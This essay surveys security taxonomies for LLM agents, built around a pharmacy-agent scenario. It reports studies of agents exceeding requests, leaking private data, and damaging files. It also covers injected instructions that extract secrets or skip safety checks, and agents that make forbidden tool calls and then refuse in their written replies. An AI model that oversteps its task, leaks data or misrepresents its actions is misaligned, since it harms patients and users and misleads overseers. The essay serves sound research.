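In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) follow LLM systems through eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, and label attacks with eight "security objectives": the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, plus safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and agency control. Agency control, the unusual one, means that a model cannot exceed what its user intended, what its tools permit or what the organisation's policy allows.

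The stopped tablet fits fairly well under agency control, because the agent went beyond the customer's request. But it also fits under integrity as Natanzi and Tang define it, which includes correct model behaviour and correct tool arguments. Agency control is also close to what Baek and colleagues call action and authorisation integrity.

Fairness is harder to accept as a security objective. If a loan system rejects good applicants from one neighbourhood and no attacker is involved, the system needs fixing, but it isn't obvious that the security team should fix it.

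*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of 206 works, treats security, safety, privacy, explainability, fairness and accountability as six separate dimensions of trustworthiness. Security consists of the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability and deals with deliberate attacks, while safety deals with unintended harm to software, finances or people.

This division is clear in principle, but applying it requires knowing what caused the failure. The disappearance of an allergy from a customer's record would be a security failure if an injected instruction caused it and a safety failure if a misread email did. The pharmacy may need days to find out which, and someone has to respond in the meantime.

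Mostafavi also gives each dimension a formal condition. For safety, the condition covers every irreversible action *a*:

Execute(*a*) ⇔ a human has authorised *a*

For privacy it is a standard known as differential privacy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are datasets that differ only in one person's record, M is a randomized procedure, and S is any set of possible results. When ε and δ are small, the results are almost equally likely with or without that person's record, so they reveal very little about that person. Conditions like these help an engineer check whether a system has a given property, but they do not show why the property should be on the list.

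In the Cisco framework, Chang and colleagues define AI security as protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity, and as ensuring accountability. They add accountability because people must be able to audit and control agents that act for them. They define AI safety separately, as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values, so reliability falls under safety rather than security.

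Their catalogue of threats is less strict about this. Its 19 attacker objectives include data privacy violations and "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content", which covers 25 types of content, from weapons advice to profanity, and includes a model's unintentional errors. Chang and colleagues say that harmful output need not result from an attack, yet the catalogue lists it as an attacker objective. Much of their safety material also concerns content safety, which is about what a model writes rather than what an agent does.

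Cisco sells security products, and its report includes a comparison in which only Cisco's own framework gets full marks on all seven measures. Still, the catalogue of 112 specific attack variants is detailed enough to be useful.

| | Natanzi and Tang | Mostafavi | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the additions | Inside security | Beside security | Accountability inside, safety beside |
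| Privacy | Separate objective | Separate dimension | Among the attacker objectives |
| Safety | Harmful advice and unsafe execution | Harm that nobody intended | Behaviour in line with human values |
| Reliability | No entry; integrity covers correct behaviour | No entry; safety covers coping with faults | Part of safety |
| Accountability | Separate objective | Separate dimension | Part of security |
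| Fairness | Separate objective | Separate dimension | Part of safety |
| Other additions | Agency control | Explainability | Transparency, within safety |

### What recurs, and what earns a place

Privacy, safety, fairness and accountability appear in some form in all three newer lists and in NIST's Risk Management Framework. Reliability has its own entry in the framework for cyber-physical systems and shares one in the Risk Management Framework, but the newer lists either include it under something else or don't mention it by name. By a simple count, accountability is a stronger candidate than reliability for the third addition.

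The number of lists that include a category is weak evidence, though, because the lists are not independent. Natanzi and Tang checked their scheme against NIST's taxonomy of attacks, Mostafavi relates technical controls to NIST's Risk Management Framework, and Chang and colleagues reviewed both documents. Some of the agreement is also only in the words used. Mostafavi uses "safety" for accidents with no attacker, while Natanzi and Tang also use it for stopping people from getting round a model's rules, which NIST would call misuse.

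The added categories overlap with the existing ones in much the same places each time. Natanzi and Tang mention training data under confidentiality and its memorisation under privacy. Mostafavi puts an agent's private memories under both. Safety, reliability and agency control all overlap with integrity, unsurprisingly, because people have used that term so broadly.

Of these authors, only Parker offers an explicit test for membership. NIST's taxonomy of attacks has an implicit one, since a property is included if attackers try to violate it. That rule includes misuse but excludes unreliability that no attacker causes. The three newer lists give no rule for adding entries, even where they define the ones they have, so there is no obvious reason to stop at six or eight.

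The triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability might not survive a strict test either. In *Defining Information Security* (2017), the philosophers Lundgren and Möller look for conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for security, and they would replace the triad with a definition based on appropriate access. A time lock makes a safe more secure by making its contents unavailable, so availability can't always be necessary. If somebody takes a system administrator's children hostage, nobody has read, changed or blocked anything until the administrator obeys an order. Few people would call the system secure in the meantime, so the three properties together are not sufficient.

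It would therefore be unfair to require privacy, safety and reliability to pass a test that the original three categories fail. Parker's test is more forgiving, but it applies only after somebody agrees that security people should prevent the loss. A pharmacy that relied on NIST's taxonomy of attacks would exclude the stopped tablet at that step. One that used Natanzi and Tang's eight objectives could include it, but integrity, safety and agency control would all cover it, and Parker's test gives a verdict only when exactly one category fits.

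## Is privacy more than confidentiality?

The U.S. Code counts protecting personal privacy as part of confidentiality. This works well enough when someone steals a patient's file, because the thief has no right to read it and so breaches both the file's confidentiality and the patient's privacy. Cases are harder when the people or programs involved do have a right to the information.

Suppose the office manager of a haulage firm emails the pharmacy to say that a parcel for one of the firm's drivers was due at reception on Tuesday and nobody has seen it. The pharmacy's agent looks up the order and correctly replies that the driver's epilepsy tablets left the warehouse this morning and should arrive by four, which reveals to the driver's employer that he has epilepsy.

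### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, which Schneier and Ottenheimer count as a kind of integrity, comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who proposed it as a theory of privacy in 2004. As Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues explain in *PrivacyFlow* (2026), five parameters describe any flow of information, and a flow violates privacy if it departs from the norms of its original setting. In the driver's case they are:

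- Sender: the pharmacy, through its agent.
- Recipient: the driver's employer.
- Subject: the driver.
- Type of information: the name of a prescription medicine.
- Transmission principle (the terms on which the information moves): the driver gave his details in confidence, so that the pharmacy could dispense his tablets.

Changing any one of these can make the flow acceptable. The agent could properly tell the driver's doctor about the tablets. It could tell the employer that a parcel will arrive by four. It could name the medicine to the employer if the driver had asked it to, perhaps for a medical check at work. *Loose Lips* (2026), a paper on leaks in conversations between agents, contrasts a physician with a bank loan officer, who should not receive the same medical data.

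The pharmacy's software checks much less than this. It confirms that the agent may read orders and send email, and it might also confirm that the address belongs to someone who wrote in. All three checks pass because none of them tests whether the message's contents are appropriate for its recipient.

The employer was not authorised to learn about the tablets, so the reply is a loss of confidentiality under the ordinary definition, even though the access checks missed it. The case shows that the usual controls are too coarse for an agent, but it does not show that privacy needs its own category. Harms in which nobody receives information they were not allowed to have are better evidence for a separate category.

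### Harms that need no leak

One such harm is inference. Thirty experts at a workshop described in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that an agent's ordinary work can reveal things its user never told it. If a user keeps asking an agent to read messages aloud, the agent can infer something about the user's eyesight. A pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries could reveal when a house is empty.

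Aggregation is similar, but uses facts that are already available. In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) show ChatGPT's research tool finding the name of somebody's cat in a comment buried in a web page's code. The name was already public, so finding it didn't breach confidentiality. But people use pets' names to answer password-recovery questions, and the tool lets someone find such a name with one request instead of a patient search.

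Organisations can also reuse information for a purpose its subject did not expect. Until September 2025, according to Mireshghallah and Li, Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' conversations unless users reported them. Under its new policy, it would train on them unless users opted out, and would keep those conversations for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic was entitled to hold the conversations under both policies, but the new one let it train on them by default.

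Finally, people may be unable to correct or delete what a system holds about them. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumers' ChatGPT conversations, including those they had deleted. Agents make deletion technically harder because, as Jenkins and colleagues note, an agent's memories become entangled with the state it needs to do its job. If the driver asks the pharmacy to forget his epilepsy, the pharmacy must find every saved note that mentions the condition and every later note that depends on those notes.

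Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. They found that 92% dealt with either models memorising training data or the direct exposure of users' chats, while only 2% dealt with leaks through agents and the data they retrieve.

### Two lists of privacy goals

Privacy engineers have turned these concerns into design goals. NIST published three in 2017, in NIST IR 8062, as a counterpart to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Predictability means people can make reliable assumptions about how a system handles personal information. Manageability means its operators can alter, delete or selectively disclose individual pieces of that information. Disassociability means the system links the information it processes to individuals only as far as its operation requires.

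NIST reasoned that many privacy problems arise when a system does what its owner intended. It gave the example of smart electricity meters. Some communities objected to them mainly because the readings can show what people do at home, rather than because they thought the utility would fail to keep the readings secure.

Germany's data protection authorities use a similar list in their Standard Data Protection Model. They keep confidentiality, integrity and availability, and add unlinkability (nobody combines data across purposes), transparency (people can find out what happens to their data) and intervenability (people can have it corrected, blocked or erased). The model also includes data minimisation (collecting and keeping no more data than the purpose needs).

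| Harm | NIST goal | German goal | Coverage by the triad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference and aggregation | Disassociability | Unlinkability | None if the person drawing the inference may see all the data |
| Reuse for another purpose | Predictability | Unlinkability, transparency | None if the same organisation reuses it |
| No way to correct an error | Manageability | Intervenability | Integrity, if it means accuracy |
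| No way to delete | Manageability | Intervenability | None |

The last row is the clearest gap. An organisation can keep a well-guarded record forever without any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

### Do agents respect context?

Experiments on agents have concentrated on inappropriate disclosure, which is easier to score than reuse or failure to delete. PrivacyLens (2024), an important early test, turned privacy norms into short stories and simulated agent runs, then asked models both to judge a disclosure and to choose the final action. Its main lesson, according to the later test *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), is that a model's stated judgement about privacy may not predict what it does. But PrivacyLens gave the model all the context in advance and scored only one action.

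Staab and colleagues built a more realistic test, PrivacyBench, with 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences. In each sequence, an agent works through about six tasks using email, a calendar and notes, and new messages arrive between tasks. Nothing is labelled "confidential", so the agent must work out what is sensitive. No attacker is involved, and the agent can complete every task without an improper disclosure.

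For each sensitive fact, the benchmark lists the people in the story who may know it. The agent fails a step if it discloses the fact to anyone else. The six models tested passed between 68.1% and 89.5% of individual steps, but completed only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences without a violation. Most of that drop occurs because one failed step fails the whole sequence. If steps were independent, the model that passed 89.5% of them would pass six in a row 0.895⁶ ≈ 51% of the time, close to its actual 52.9%.

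Between 85.6% and 92.3% of the leaks happened on steps where the agent did what the user wanted. A company that measured only whether its agent finished tasks would miss most of them. In a smaller trial, the personal agent OpenClaw was asked to share volunteers' details with a food bank coordinator and included a volunteer's history of addiction recovery.

Telling the agents to protect privacy made little difference. In Staab and colleagues' tests on three models, the share of steps without a violation changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it fell in two cases. In a slower method, the agent recorded where each piece of data came from and predicted what each recipient could infer from it, then revised the plan, blocked it or asked the user before acting. This reduced failures by 53% to 80%, but one model's average task-completion score fell from 0.902 to 0.716.

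In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested twelve combinations of newer models and agent frameworks, the software that runs a model's tool calls, on 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In a single run, the agents leaked protected information on between 32.5% of tasks (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) and 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework). Claude Opus 5 leaked on 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw, so the model alone does not determine the leak rate.

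These rates come from a stress test and should not be expected in everyday use. Guo and colleagues worded the requests to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. The ranking of models also differs between tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst here but had the best privacy scores of the six unmodified agents in PrivacyBench. Other Gemini models wrote and judged PrivacyBench, which may have helped Gemini 3.8 Flash, though the two tests also differ in many other ways.

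On average, agents leaked 17.1% of protected credit-card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They seem to recognise data that looks sensitive in any setting, but do much worse with data that is sensitive only in a particular one, which is the distinction contextual integrity makes.

Two other tests suggest that helpful agents overshare because sending everything they find ensures that they include what the recipient needs. ToolPrivacyBench examines cases where an agent gives a private fact to a tool that needs it for one step of a job, and also to tools that don't. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, violation rates ranged from 15.80% to 50.87%, and models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.40).

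### What connecting tools adds

Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in the Machine*, avoided judgements about context by testing only confidentiality. They put a string s, such as a four-digit key, where the agent could find it, and told the agent to keep it secret. They counted a leak if s appeared in any output the attacker could see. This is much easier to score than an allow-set, because nobody has to decide who ought to know what.

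The first attacks targeted models that had the secret in their instructions and no tools. The smaller of two Llama 3.1 models leaked it in 14.6% of attempts and the larger in 22.4%. When the secret was instead available through a single connected tool, the rates were 20.3% and 63.0%.

Evertz and colleagues conclude that tools can increase leakage "even in the absence of an attacker". Their experiments do not establish this, because every test with a tool included an attack, and the models without tools leaked nothing when asked harmless questions. The results do show that connecting a tool can make an attack much more effective. PrivacyBench is better evidence of leaks without an attacker.

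### From flows to actions

Context matters for actions as well as for information. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting an email, which may be tidying up or destroying something important, depending on the email and the purpose. According to UMass, in *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud now uses their design in its platform for business agents. The software compares each proposed tool call with the user's intent and a set of plain-language rules before the call runs.

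By 2026 this had become a proposal for a new security goal. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, list "contextual security" beside confidentiality, integrity and availability, and trace it to contextual integrity. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define it formally. They write the context at step t as

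C = (p, Tr, M, E, S, G)

where p is the user's request, Tr is everything the agent has done and observed so far, M is its memory, E is the state of the outside systems, S is the set of authenticated sources, and G is a graph of who may reach what. An action is secure in that context only if it has all four of these properties:

- Source authorisation: the instruction came from somebody entitled to give it.
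- Task alignment: the agent is pursuing a goal that such a person authorised.
- Action alignment: this particular action serves that goal.
- Data isolation: information stays within its permission boundaries.

Members of the same team argue in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) that nobody can recognise an attack from the action alone. One of them went through all 45 injected tasks in two standard security tests and found a plausible innocent reason for every one. Sending $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000 looks like money laundering, but a house buyer with a daily transfer limit might do the same. One person's explanations are modest evidence about how often such requests are innocent, but they are enough to show that a filter can't identify an attack from the wording.

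Contextual security handles the pharmacy's stopped tablet better than the narrow kinds of integrity did. The customer was entitled to ask, and repeating her other medicines was an authorised goal, but reordering the stopped tablet did not serve that goal, so action alignment failed even though there was no attack. Such failures are hard to detect because the definition relies on functions that infer what the user wanted and what each action is for, and Siu and colleagues accept that perfect versions of these functions may not exist. Villa and colleagues' predicate φ had the same problem.

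Data isolation handles the driver's case less well because it follows the permission graph, which connects people and systems to resources. If the pharmacy lets a firm's reception ask about deliveries to its address, the graph links the manager to the driver's order, and the reply may be allowed. To prevent this, someone would have to split the order into delivery status and contents and give the manager access only to the status. Contextual security takes from Nissenbaum the idea that context determines what is acceptable, but it replaces social norms with permissions. This makes it a weaker test of privacy, though it is a promising test of whether an agent did what it was asked.

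### Is privacy just confidentiality with a finer policy?

Splitting the order in two would have protected the driver, which suggests that the pharmacy's access policy was just too crude. Perhaps every privacy violation is an unauthorised disclosure under a fine enough policy. PrivacyBench gives this view some support, because it sets out to test contextual integrity but scores it with a list of who may know each fact, which is effectively an access policy.

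Some finer policies are also practical. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving an assistant separate credentials for work and home, so that a service can stop it from filling in a personal form with information from office documents. The pharmacy could let its agent name medicines only to patients and their doctors. This rule would be easy to write and would prevent the most obvious harm.

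The rule would still miss many disclosures. Suppose the agent tells the haulage firm only that the driver's parcel needs a signature because it contains a medicine that is dangerous to stop suddenly. The agent has named neither the medicine nor the illness, but a manager who has seen the driver have a seizure will understand what the medicine is for. Staab and colleagues found such disclosures in their tests, including an agent that mentioned "medical hardship" to a hospital creditor that could check the clinical records. They argue that no rule written in advance can suit every combination of people and circumstances.

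A defender could answer that the policy should cover what a recipient might infer and the purpose for which they may use the information. Such a policy would come close to contextual integrity, at least for disclosures. But "authorised" would then mean "appropriate", and somebody would still have to decide what is appropriate, which is what contextual integrity was supposed to describe. This would stretch the word "confidentiality" in the same way as "integrity".

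Even this enlarged policy doesn't cover a customer who wants her record erased. Everyone who can see the record may be authorised, and the uses may be the ones she first agreed to, but she no longer wants the pharmacy to have it. The reply therefore works for a large share of the leaks in the agent experiments but not for deletion, where the complaint isn't about disclosure.

However, contextual integrity relies on settled norms, which may not exist yet for an agent that carries information between a pharmacy, an employer and somebody else's agent. The Valencia experts disagreed about whether to adapt the theory or discard it. Kim and colleagues cite a review which found that many papers using the theory simplify it and neglect the norms it depends on. Privacy may be a distinct concern that nobody has a good way to measure in full.

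### When keeping records is the problem

Privacy can also conflict with the other security goals. To find out why the agent reordered the stopped tablet, the pharmacy needs the customer's email, her order history, the notes in the agent's memory and a list of every tool call. It can't know which conversation will go wrong, so it has to log all of them. The logs then contain a detailed history of every customer's illnesses, complaints and changes of address.

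Jenkins and colleagues describe a paradox of traceability, in which the records that make an agent accountable can also be a form of surveillance. In their example, a medical agent needs an audit trail because its mistakes could be catastrophic, but that trail contains intimate facts about patients. Live supervision is a poor substitute for records, because people who approve an agent's actions mostly fail to notice privacy harms.

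This conflict already affects ordinary chatbots. Mireshghallah and Li report that, as of September 2025, Anthropic could keep prompts for up to two years if its safety classifiers had flagged them, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Google kept conversations that human reviewers had read, even if the user deleted them. A company that wants to catch abuse has good reasons to keep this data, but a user who pressed "delete" would reasonably think the conversation was gone.

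Better engineering can reduce the conflict. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails, limits on who can open incident records, and different retention periods for routine data and evidence that regulators need. The pharmacy could keep a bare list of tool calls for years and the text of emails for a month. But a false note in the agent's memory may cause harm long after the email that produced it has been deleted, so no setting gives the pharmacy both complete evidence and early deletion.

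A good security officer might shorten the log anyway, since nobody can steal a deleted record. That reason weakens as the log becomes better protected, but the customer may object to even a perfectly protected log. If the pharmacy rated the log only for confidentiality, integrity and availability, it could rate all three high, encrypt the log, prevent anyone from altering it and store a spare copy. But it would have no separate entry for recording that it kept too much data.

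## Is safety more than integrity?

A woman takes a cholesterol tablet that her pharmacy sends every month. Her doctor puts her on an antibiotic, which the same pharmacy supplies, and two days later she emails the pharmacy for her usual repeat. The agent finds a valid prescription, confirms that she is allowed the tablets and sends them. Some antibiotics stop the body from clearing some cholesterol drugs. The combination can destroy muscle, and she ends up in hospital.

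The agent misread what the customer with the stopped tablet told it about the change, but this customer said nothing it could misread. Nobody attacked the agent, it stayed within its permissions, and her record correctly listed both medicines. The pharmacists had always checked for interactions out of habit, so nobody thought to write the check into the agent's instructions.

Most people would call this a safety failure. It is harder to say whether it is also an integrity failure, partly because people who write about AI use "safety" in at least three ways.

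### Three meanings of safety

Engineers usually use "safety" to mean freedom from physical and material harm. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993), a survey of how different engineering traditions treat dangerous computer systems, defines it as the avoidance of unplanned events that cause death, injury, illness, loss of property or environmental harm. The definition includes the word "unplanned" because engineers also assess the safety of weapons. *Safety Impact*, a rating scale from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, is slightly broader. It also grades financial and psychological harm, and its worst grade includes both multiple deaths and the collapse of a financial system.

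Much of Cisco's framework covers content safety, which concerns only what a model writes. A model that reliably refuses to explain how to make a bomb can still send the wrong tablets.

AI safety in the broad sense covers much more than integrity. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists toxic text, rogue AIs beyond human control and cars that hit pedestrians among the concerns of AI safety. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) point out in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 also includes deliberate misuse. They prefer a definition that covers only unintended harm, at any scale up to human extinction.

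*Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (Dawid, Harting and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety" for the protection its system gets from signed files and from running code in a sealed environment, which most practitioners would call security. The rest of this comparison with integrity uses "safety" in the engineers' sense, in which the interacting prescription is a safety failure.

### Accident and attack, or inward and outward harm

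There are two common ways to separate safety from security, and they give different answers about whether safety adds anything to the triad.

Lin and colleagues divide the two by intent, as Mostafavi does, with safety for accidents and security for attacks. They illustrate this with Alice, who sends Bob a message, m:

1. Noise on the line may corrupt m, so Alice attaches a checksum, S = CRC(m), which anyone can compute from the message by a public rule.
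2. Bob computes the checksum of whatever arrives and compares it with S. If they differ, he knows that something went wrong.
3. Eve, who wants to change the message, replaces m with m′ and attaches CRC(m′). Bob's comparison succeeds and he suspects nothing.
4. Alice therefore switches to a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), where k is a secret key that she shares with Bob. Eve doesn't have k, so she cannot produce a valid code for m′.

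The example explains why accidents and attacks need different tools. But Alice wants both tools to ensure that the message arrives unaltered, which is integrity. If safety just means protection against accidents, adding it to the triad would add causes of loss but no new kinds of loss.

The other division goes by the direction of the harm. Clements and StJohn-Green, in *Safety Versus Security*, a paper about the nuclear industry, repeat a formula they credit to Barry Boehm: safety means that the system must not harm the world, and security means that the world must not harm the system. Here are four cases at the pharmacy, sorted both ways:

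| Case | By intent | By direction of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends tablets that interact | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies the order database | Security | Security |
| A burst pipe destroys the order database | Safety | Security |
| An injected email makes the agent send a dangerous dose | Security | Both, since the email subverts the agent and the agent then harms a patient |

Qi and colleagues also distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm, but they describe security as protection from malicious outsiders. The burst pipe then falls under neither, because it harms the system unintentionally.

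Direction is the more useful division for deciding whether to add safety, because it identifies harm to people or things outside the system, which the triad leaves out. But it requires people to agree where the system ends. If an agent wipes a customer's laptop, the company that supplied the agent sees the laptop as part of the outside world, but the customer may well think of the agent and the laptop as one system.

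Industries do not agree on what "safety" and "security" mean. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared how the power grid, nuclear and telecommunications industries use the two words, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Some languages add to the confusion by using one word for both. Clements and StJohn-Green describe a talk on nuclear security for Spanish-speaking managers that almost went ahead before somebody noticed that *seguridad* means both safety and security. They worry that a manager might turn down a security budget in the belief that *seguridad* is already funded.

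### What integrity did the pharmacy lose?

Qi and colleagues distinguish data integrity from system integrity. Data integrity means that nobody has altered information without authority. System integrity means that a system performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation. The woman's record was intact, and nobody had manipulated the agent. The record also passed ISO's test of accuracy and completeness, because it listed both medicines.

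Even Siu and colleagues' four-part definition of contextual security, which ruled out the stopped tablet, seems to allow this case. The customer was entitled to ask, a repeat was an authorised goal, sending the tablets served that goal, and no information went where it shouldn't.

A defender of the triad could answer that the decision itself lacked integrity, but that requires a standard for a sound decision. The decision was sound by the pharmacy's written instructions, but not by what the pharmacy would have wanted if it had thought about interactions. Rushby discusses a similar argument among engineers who treat safety as one part of dependability. They can say that some requirements are real even though nobody wrote them down, and that people may recognise them only in hindsight.

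This answer is partly right, since no pharmacy intends to harm its customers. But the analyst has to know that the combination was dangerous before calling the decision corrupt, so the judgement is entirely about safety, even if the result is labelled an integrity failure.

The other possible answer is that the pharmacy lost no integrity. Rushby writes that a system can be perfectly reliable and still unsafe if its services were specified wrongly. He cites some evidence that this is common, a study of 197 potentially serious faults that engineers found while testing software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Only three were coding errors, and the other 194 were problems in the specifications. The study covered spacecraft rather than pharmacies, and the faults were caught in testing before any accident, but programs that faithfully carry out bad specifications are clearly a real problem.

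*Integrity*, a chapter on the term, contrasts two usages. In one, integrity means that all changes to a system have been proper. Safety engineers use the other, found in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, where integrity is roughly the probability that a safety function works when needed. The pharmacy's agent had no function for checking interactions, so it had no safety function of that kind whose integrity could fail.

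"None" is the better answer, because the agent broke a constraint on what may happen to a patient. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes goals that an agent completes, such as parking a car, from goals that it must respect the whole time, such as not hitting anything. The pharmacy gave its agent a goal to complete (send the repeat) but never stated the one to respect (don't send a combination that injures the patient).

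A separate heading for safety would have made that omission easier to spot. Somebody checking integrity would find the record in order, while a safety check uses hazard analysis to work backwards from an injured patient to the missing check. NIST's 2004 rating scheme would not count the woman's injury, because it did not result from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The two starting points also lead to different designs. Rushby uses safety researcher Nancy Leveson's example of a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor when its readings go out of range. The obvious program marks every reading as fine and then looks for bad ones. If it stalls halfway, it may miss a dangerous reading. A safer program marks every reading as bad and clears each one only after checking it. If this program stalls, it shuts down the reactor unnecessarily but doesn't let it overheat. The pharmacy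 could do the same by blocking every repeat until an interaction check clears it. If the check fails to run, the parcel is late, but nobody gets a dangerous combination.

### How often do agents do harm?

Researchers have started to measure harmful actions by tool-using agents, and the most useful results separate harmless requests from hostile ones.

In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 356 office tasks in a sealed environment with a real browser, file system and command line, plus simulated colleagues and customers. Afterwards, a script checked the files and websites for damage, and another model read each run to catch unsafe attempts. Among runs that reached the risky step, the reviewing model judged 49% unsafe for Claude Sonnet 4, the lowest rate of the seven, and 73% for o3-mini, the highest.

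Agents were no safer with harmless requests than with hostile ones. When nobody meant harm, they behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model. The range was 30% to 81% when the user was malicious, and 45% to 69% when the user was honest but a colleague or customer was not. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the lowest rate with malicious users (30%) and the highest with harmless requests (85.7%). It had apparently learned to refuse malicious users, which helps little when the request is innocent and the danger lies in how the agent carries it out.

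These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tasks all contained a trap, so the figures are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary office work. They may also be too low. Human reviewers judged 71.7% of a sample of GPT-4o's runs unsafe, while the automated judge flagged only 35.9% of them.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models using only harmless requests. The researchers started from 200 ordinary coding tasks and had AI models reword each one slightly, over up to five rounds, until a test agent completed the task but also did some damage. AI judges then picked the best 150. In one of these, the user asks for a script that adds one file's contents to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. The agent prevents duplicates by emptying the first file, which the user never asked it to change.

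Four stronger agents that were not used to build the test completed 95.1% of the tasks on average. They completed 58.2% while causing the damage and 37.0% without causing it. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 44.7% without causing it. Chen and colleagues chose the tasks because other models had already gone wrong on them, so 58.2% is not the rate at which coding agents cause damage in general. Human reviewers also rejected four of the 25 tasks they sampled from the final set, for reasons such as a faulty damage test. The results still show that a company will miss a lot of harm if it measures only whether its agents finish the job.

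Much of the evidence that people cite for agent "safety" shows ordinary security losses that happen by accident. Emptying a file destroys information, and the statutory definition of integrity covers improper destruction without requiring an attacker. Weakened access controls, another kind of damage that Chen and colleagues looked for, threaten confidentiality. About half of the eight risk categories in *OpenAgentSafety* also fit the triad, including lost data, breached privacy and compromised computers. Financial loss, legal violations and harmful decisions fit less well, and neither test measured bodily injury. This evidence is a good argument for dropping the attacker from the definition of a security failure, but a weaker one for adding a new category.

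The content safety of a model's replies is a poor guide to whether its actions are safe. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared what six models wrote with what they did, in 17,420 runs set in regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance. Most of the requests tried to get the agent to misuse sensitive data. All six models sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their written reply. This happened 219 times even in runs where the instructions told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool.

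Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the text after the last tool call, so some of these models may have fetched the data, read it and then declined to hand it over, which would be less hypocritical than it sounds. Either way, someone who read only the replies would have recorded a refusal and missed that the agent had opened the files.

### The case for managing them together

Safety and security teams need to work together because attackers can target safety systems. *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) discusses the first reported cyber-attack on a system designed to bring an industrial plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. The attack did not involve a language model, but the same thing could happen at the pharmacy. If the pharmacy adds an interaction check and an email containing injected instructions gets the agent to skip it, the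 check does not protect the patient.

Attackers can also invalidate the calculations that safety engineers rely on. Suppose the pharmacy installs two independent checks, each of which misses one dangerous order in a thousand. Together they should miss one in a million, but an attacker who can switch off both gets every dangerous order through. Bloomfield and Netkachova warn that security problems can undermine the independence of safety barriers, and argue for analysing safety and security together.

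More broadly, Qi and colleagues fear that somebody will leave security out if one group uses "safety" to include security without saying so and another takes it to mean only preventing accidents. This has happened with medical devices. Manufacturers in the United States already had to follow a framework for managing safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 telling them to consider cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on it in 2022. Qi and colleagues also found that one 2023 technical report on a language model used "safety" 299 times and used "security" five times, but never used "security" to mean protecting the model from attack.

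### The case against merging them

None of this requires a single category or team, and there are good reasons to avoid both. Clements and StJohn-Green want safety and security people to design systems together from the start, but they are wary of letting safety absorb security. Security staff have to think like an adversary and may have to change a system within hours, while safety staff generally assume that the system will stay as its designers described it.

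The methods differ in a way that one can write down. Let θ stand for a model's settings, x for a request and L for the loss when the model handles that request badly. Qi and colleagues describe work on accidents as minimising the average loss over the requests that people ordinarily send, and work on attacks as minimising the worst loss that an adversary can cause:

- Accidents: choose θ to minimise E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from ordinary use.
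- Attacks: choose θ to minimise max L(θ, x), over every x that an attacker could send.

A fault that an ordinary user would trigger once in a million requests barely affects the average loss, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time. Lowering the worst loss can also raise the average loss, as Vassilev and colleagues warned. For example, if the pharmacy trained its agent to distrust any email that tells it to depart from the record, the agent would resist more prompt injections but also ignore more customers who write that a doctor has stopped one of their tablets.

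Safety and security also call for different evidence. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, explain that safety engineers multiply the likelihood of a failure by its consequences and treat the two as independent. They aren't independent for attacks, because a more valuable target attracts more attackers. Past failures are a reasonable guide to future accidents but a much weaker guide to future attacks, because attackers can adopt new techniques as soon as someone publishes them.

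Evidence of safety is no easier to get for safety-critical systems. Sifakis puts the tolerable failure rate for these systems at around 10⁻⁸ per hour, which AI components cannot guarantee on their own. Demonstrating such a rate by testing alone would take about 10⁸ hours without a failure, or more than 11,000 years, by Rushby's rule of thumb.

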